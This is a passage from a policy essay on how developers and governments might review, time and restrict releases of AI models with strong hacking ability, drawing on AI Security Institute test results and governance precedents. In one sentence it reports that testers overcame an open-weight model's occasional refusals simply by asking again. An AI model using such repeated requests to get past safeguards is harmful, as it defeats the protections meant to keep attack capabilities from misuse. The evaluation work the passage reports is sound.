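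Anthropic's revision came with published reasons and a record, which many government reviews lack, but its timing was a weakness. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead unsafely, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and named the event that would release Anthropic from it. OpenAI took a similar approach in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's new policy also took effect the day it was published, so the public had no chance to object beforehand.

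Some critics expected that Anthropic would no longer do anything that seriously interfered with its business. Its recent voluntary delays in training and releasing new models are evidence against that prediction, though the company can end the delays whenever it chooses.

Since February, Anthropic (2026) has slightly strengthened the outside check on its risk reports. Version 3.2 of its policy, dated 29 April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, ask for an external review of a report. The trustees must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, but they can't use this power to stop a model. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, the fourth revision in less than five months. Frequent corrections are sensible in a fast-moving field, but a reader who wants to know what Anthropic had promised on a given day has to compare several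 texts.

In its first roadmap progress update, on 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects. Launching a project and finishing a report are easy to confirm, but neither shows that a model has become safer. Reviewers should later check what the projects achieved. Anthropic keeps past roadmaps online, so outsiders can at least see whether it has quietly made a goal easier.

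### Fixed dates, triggers and expiry clauses

A fixed date keeps people from forgetting a restriction or putting off an awkward discussion of it. It also gives everyone time to prepare. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero, which searches for software flaws, announced dates for shortening the time between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and publishing it. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that this period will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic dropped the 90-day convention in November 2026 and now allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others.

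Both cited the same evidence that attackers can use AI to rediscover flaws and exploit them faster. Some security researchers disagree with the remedy, including Marcus Hutchins, who warns that the shorter deadlines will exhaust maintainers until they give up. Because Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages, it has time to find out whether he is right before it reaches 30 days. To use that time, it must measure how many makers meet the 60-day limit and be willing to stop there.

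Important events can happen between scheduled reviews, so a plan can also include *event triggers*, which are developments that prompt an early review. For a hacking model, these could include a theft of the model, a new way around its safeguards, a serious attack that used it, or the release of an open-weight model with similar abilities. Some triggers should favour relaxing the restriction, such as the repair of most of the flaws that justified it, because otherwise every early review will be about tightening it.

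A trigger for review fails if nobody notices the event, or if the person who notices has a reason to stay quiet. OpenAI promises to update a model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", but OpenAI itself judges whether that has happened. Planners can reduce this problem by choosing events that outsiders can see, and by letting an independent evaluator or a set number of affected organisations call a review.

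An *expiry clause* ends a power or restriction on a set date unless someone renews it, which prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent by default. In 2001 Congress attached one to a section of the Patriot Act that let the government demand business records. Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011, before the public knew that the NSA was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and when the power expired in June 2015, Congress restored it only in a form that ended the bulk collection. Each expiry date forced a decision, but Congress made real changes only after the public learned how the power was being used.

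Expiry clauses can also end something useful by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had wide support in both parties, but it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the federal budget.

Planners need to choose what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. An emergency government order, like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026, should lapse. A safeguard against a severe danger should stay in place until someone decides to remove it, especially if removal would be irreversible. To prevent indefinite delay, the plan could pass the decision to another body after a month. No such rule applied when the White House missed its deadline for replacing the 2024 biology policy.

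A restriction on a hacking model could use all these methods. The developer would review the restriction on fixed dates, and earlier if a listed event occurred. To renew it at each review, the developer would have to give fresh reasons. If the developer failed to decide, an outside body would make the decision.

### Recognising an empty review

American law requires regular reviews of national emergencies, but Congress has often skipped them and presidential renewals have become routine. Since 1976 the law has required both chambers of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, and for decades they didn't. An emergency also expires after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. Some renewals were surely justified, but the routine notices make it hard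 to tell which.

Missing evidence is usually the easiest sign to spot. A reader can compare two consecutive reviews and look for a test result, incident or repair count that appears only in the second. If there is none, the reviewers probably renewed the decision without re-examining it, and they may have had nothing to examine. The intelligence agencies, for example, can't learn whether their disclosures led to patches because they don't collect the figures. A plan should therefore name in advance who will gather the evidence for its first review.

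A lack of recorded dissent is more ambiguous, since people sometimes agree. But these questions involve uncertain dangers and competing interests, so a long run of unanimous decisions should make readers ask whether people with opposing views took part. After the US biosecurity board's divided vote on Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, readers knew the count and could judge one dissenter's complaint about the meeting for themselves. The Equities Review Board could publish the number of divided votes each year without identifying any of the software flaws it discussed.

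Reviewers may also have no power to change the result. A company can ask outside experts to review a restriction after it has signed contracts that depend on lifting it, or ask them only whether staff followed the rules when the rules themselves are in question. Before agreeing to take part, a reviewer can ask which decisions are still open, who must respond to the findings and by what date. An outsider can check whether any past review changed something the company or agency wanted to keep.

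## Fitting the steps to the pace of releases

If planners wait until a dangerous model exists before starting any of the steps, newer models will probably have overtaken it by the time they finish. The Cambridge review board took four months to advise on recombinant DNA, and France's climate convention met for about nine months. But in April 2026, the second AI model to complete a simulated attack on a company network came only about three weeks after the first.

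### How fast hacking ability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, tracks hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone. Its testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then calculate the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

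In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" both trends. The institute could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

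The general pace is better supported than the exact figure. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give 4.2 months. But only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of those, so the tests can no longer measure models this capable well.

The simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and Willison (2026) linked to the institute's result in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* on 14 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the institute announced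 on 30 April that GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute therefore published its Mythos result 16 to 23 days before its GPT-5.5 result. Anthropic had expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to build similar models.

A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second network, which no earlier model had done. This version had no new name or separate launch, so a plan triggered by product launches would not have covered the improvement.

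No one was defending these networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Epoch AI, a research group, also notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat each gain on a test as an equal gain in harm. Developers still have to decide who gets each model, and to do so as fast as new models arrive.

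Planners can anticipate some of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models reached about 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. The Forum concludes that models' ability to find real flaws is also on trend, while UK AISI found a break in its own trend. The two measure different things, and an industry body has some interest in presenting its members' models as unsurprising. Still, a forecast that is off by several points is accurate enough for officials to use in deciding to start recruiting a citizens' panel.

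### How long a restriction can buy time

Restricting a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until they can get them elsewhere, most likely from an open-weight model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

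The shorter figure comes from separate tests of particular skills, where GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The longer one comes from simulated networks, where it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again.

The open models were also cheap. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Willison cites Drew Breunig's point that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays, defenders must spend more on searching than attackers do. Cheap open models would then help anyone short of money, including most small hospitals and most criminals.

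If the gap of 4 to 7 months had applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. The institute warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the big jump of that spring. Later tests suggest that they took longer. UK AISI and CAISI tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels of writing exploits. The restriction on Mythos has therefore probably provided more than seven months before an open-weight equivalent, though nobody could have relied on that in April.

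Defenders also have to use the time that a restriction gives them. By late summer, outside maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic had found, so a longer restriction alone would probably have achieved little.

By the time an open-weight equivalent exists, the developer usually has a stronger model, and the restriction can move to that one.

### How much changes between two reviews

If ability doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two reviews is

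growth = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

with both times in months. The table applies this to UK AISI's two estimates. The last column starts from a horizon of 16 minutes and uses the faster rate.

| Interval between reviews | Growth, doubling every 4.7 months | Growth, doubling every 8 months | A 16-minute horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 25 minutes |
| 1 year | 5.9 times | 2.8 times | 94 minutes |
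| 5 years | About 7,000 times | About 180 times | About 1,860 hours |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The institute published the two doubling times within a few months of each other, and switching between them changes the five-year result almost fortyfold. UK AISI says that its curve is "not a future prediction". Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it could not detect a horizon of 1,860 hours, roughly a working year. A model that handles tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous. The five-year row mainly shows that a review held after five years, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to judge models about which the original plan contained no useful information.

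Planners can also turn the formula round and choose an interval from the growth they are willing to accept:

interval = doubling time × log₂(growth)

If task length doubles every 4.7 months, reviewers have about 2.7 months to meet before it grows by half. It would grow almost sixfold between yearly reviews, which California requires for safety frameworks. Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months, and in that time task length would grow to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its starting value.

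### A calendar for one imagined model

Suppose that on day 0, a developer's tests can't rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability in a new model. If the developer took the steps one after another, it might spend 30 days on public notice, 30 on outside testing, 120 on a citizens' panel as quick as the Cambridge board, and 10 on the access decision. The first defender would get the model on day 190, more than six months later. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would by then handle tasks two and a half times as long as on day 0.

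The steps can overlap, which brings the first access forward to day 40:

| Days | Step | Does it fit? | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Notice to a public body, then to the public | Yes | A standard form and a named recipient |
| 1–30 | Outside testing, with interim findings on day 20 | Yes, if testers can start at once | Contracts, secure premises and unpublished test tasks |
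| 7 | Draft access plan | Only if the developer applies existing criteria | Criteria for ranking defenders |
| 7–30 | Consultation | Written comments and two weekends of discussion fit; recruiting a new assembly does not | A trained panel and a short list of questions it may decide |
| 31–39 | Access decision, with reasons | Yes | A named decision-maker and a route for appeals |
| 40 | Restricted release to the first defenders | Yes | Organisations that have already passed identity and security checks |
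| 130 | First review | Yes | Someone collecting evidence from day 40, and a rule for a missed deadline |

Forty days is not much longer than the 27 days OpenAI took between the first warning and the rollout of GPT-6 Astra. The month of testing also matches the longest period of early access in the US government's voluntary framework. The second weekend of discussion should come after day 20, because otherwise the panel would have only the developer's evidence to base its advice on.

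The first review falls 90 days after restricted release. If open-weight models trail by four months, the earliest equivalent would arrive around day 162, leaving reviewers about a month to warn hospitals and decide what to do about the restriction. A review after six months could come too late for that. General release would not happen before day 130 in any case.

The calendar has little slack, so testers who find something alarming on day 29 will need more time. The rules should specify in advance how much they can take and who can refuse it. New versions can also arrive partway through, as happened with Mythos Preview, and repeating the whole procedure for each one would overwhelm everybody involved. Attaching the access decision to a level of ability is more practical. The existing decision could then apply, after a week's notice, to a later model that outside testers place at the same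 level, while a model that tests higher would go back to day 0.

Some work could start before day 0. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman says OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough, before any large training run it expects to make a model much more capable. If a public body received a copy in confidence, it could have testers and a panel ready before the model existed.

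### Standing rules and a standing panel

Four pieces of work can't be done in 40 days: recruiting and teaching a new citizens' assembly, making a federal rule by notice and comment, writing fair access criteria from scratch, and arranging for outsiders to read dangerous test records. The last of these went badly with the bird flu papers, when people attempted it under a deadline. Planners have to finish this work beforehand and record the results as *standing rules*, which apply to any model that meets their conditions.

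A standing rule for AI models that can hack might read: "If outside testers confirm that a model can attack hardened systems without human help, then for 90 days only vetted defenders may use it. Makers of widely used software and operators of hospitals, water and power systems get access first." Because the rule names no product, a panel can debate the order of access long before anyone has a model to release.

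The first versions of such rules will be rough. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends publishing them anyway, since waiting for mature research could take decades. He compares companies' *if-then commitments*, which promise a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular ability, to the first release of a software product, which the maker improves as it finds problems. He suggests that critics look less at how rigorous a framework is and more at how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions it has listed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for governments to develop public policy "openly and repeatedly".

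A rough rule is the right first draft, but revising it often is useful to the public only if someone outside the company has a say in the revisions. If a developer can rewrite the rule the week before a launch, the rule doesn't really bind it. One solution is to let the developer tighten a rule at any time but loosen it only at a scheduled review.

Regulators have long handled updated flu vaccines by mainly checking what has changed, because the virus changes too quickly for a full trial of every new vaccine. The World Health Organization recommends strains twice a year, and an American manufacturer with a licensed vaccine can switch to them without repeating its large clinical trials, since regulators have already examined how the company makes the vaccine. The comparison is weaker for AI because a new model may differ from the previous one in ways that nobody thought to test.

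A *standing citizens' panel* would let organisers prepare for consultation in advance, as standing rules do for access. Organisers would draw members by lot, as for any assembly, teach them the subject over several months, and then replace a few at a time so that trained people are always available. In quiet periods, the panel would write and revise the rules that depend most on value judgments, such as how much legitimate work safeguards may block. During a 40-day calendar, it would answer only the questions those rules leave open.

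Belgium's small German-speaking Community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have served on earlier panels. They serve for 18 months, choose subjects for new panels and check what the parliament does with the recommendations. But those panels usually take a few months, so they aren't evidence that lay people can decide well in three weeks. Long-serving members may also come to think like the experts they meet every month. Shorter terms would reduce that risk but increase the cost of training members. A trial on a model that poses no great danger could show whether the timetable is realistic.

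### What waiting costs, and who would agree to it

A developer that waits 40 days may lose customers to one that doesn't. That is about twice the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the network test, so a rival could catch up before the wait ends. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It argues for common capability thresholds so that nobody loses by being careful.

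The argument is sound, but OpenAI's suggested measure suits this purpose poorly. OpenAI favours using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity may track general ability, but a small model trained to attack software could be dangerous even if it predicted ordinary prose badly. A common threshold for this calendar would need to include tests of hacking ability.

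American competition law makes it risky for the companies to agree on a common wait themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, including bare agreements among competitors to limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow development as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would probably not save the agreement if the court treated it as automatically illegal.

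In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that this precedent doesn't apply to them because they would still compete on price and quality after the wait, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test that argument.

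Some steps in the calendar carry more antitrust risk than others. A shared form for notices, joint research on testing, or outside evaluators that each company invites on its own would be fairly safe. Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors. An agreement between companies to wait 40 days carries the most risk, and existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. If Congress or a regulator set the wait, each company would be obeying the law, and companies can lawfully lobby for such a law together.

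Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development* cites a Wired report that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. Congress was also considering a bill to give companies clearer protection when they work together on safety. Altman still says that laboratories don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before they start. He is right about the measures he mentions, such as safety cases and independent auditors, because a company can adopt them alone, but that reasoning doesn't extend to an agreed delay.

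Governments have rivals too, and President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Governments also want the capability for themselves. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum that lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal control, and infers that the administration would probably be open to using AI in these operations. The article recommends realistic testing, certification by senior officials and notice to congressional committees before any such use. A government in that position is poorly placed to decide alone how long the public should wait, since it may want to use a model quickly and know that its own use will stay secret.

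Fear of rivals is a stronger objection to slowing training than to this calendar. The model already exists during the 40 days, so American officials can test it while the developer continues its research. A foreign competitor gains some sales but doesn't get closer to the frontier. If the developer stopped training for 40 days, it would lose between a fifth and a third of a four-to-seven-month lead.

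The last objection is that waiting hurts defenders. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that keeping the best models for a few approved partners is a mistake, because attackers can do real harm with mid-tier ones. Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, argues that defenders have a short period to repair their systems before open-weight models make strong hacking tools available to everyone. A 40-day delay could use up a good part of that period, based on UK AISI's figures.

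Brockman's example suggests that many defenders can start without the restricted model. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use, to examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in roughly an hour. A hospital that receives a notice on day 3 could do the same with its public-facing systems while the newer model is still in testing. The wait most harms organisations whose flaws only the newest model can find, chiefly the makers of browsers and operating systems. A standing rule could let outside testers report such flaws to them from day 1, so they can begin repairs before they have the model.
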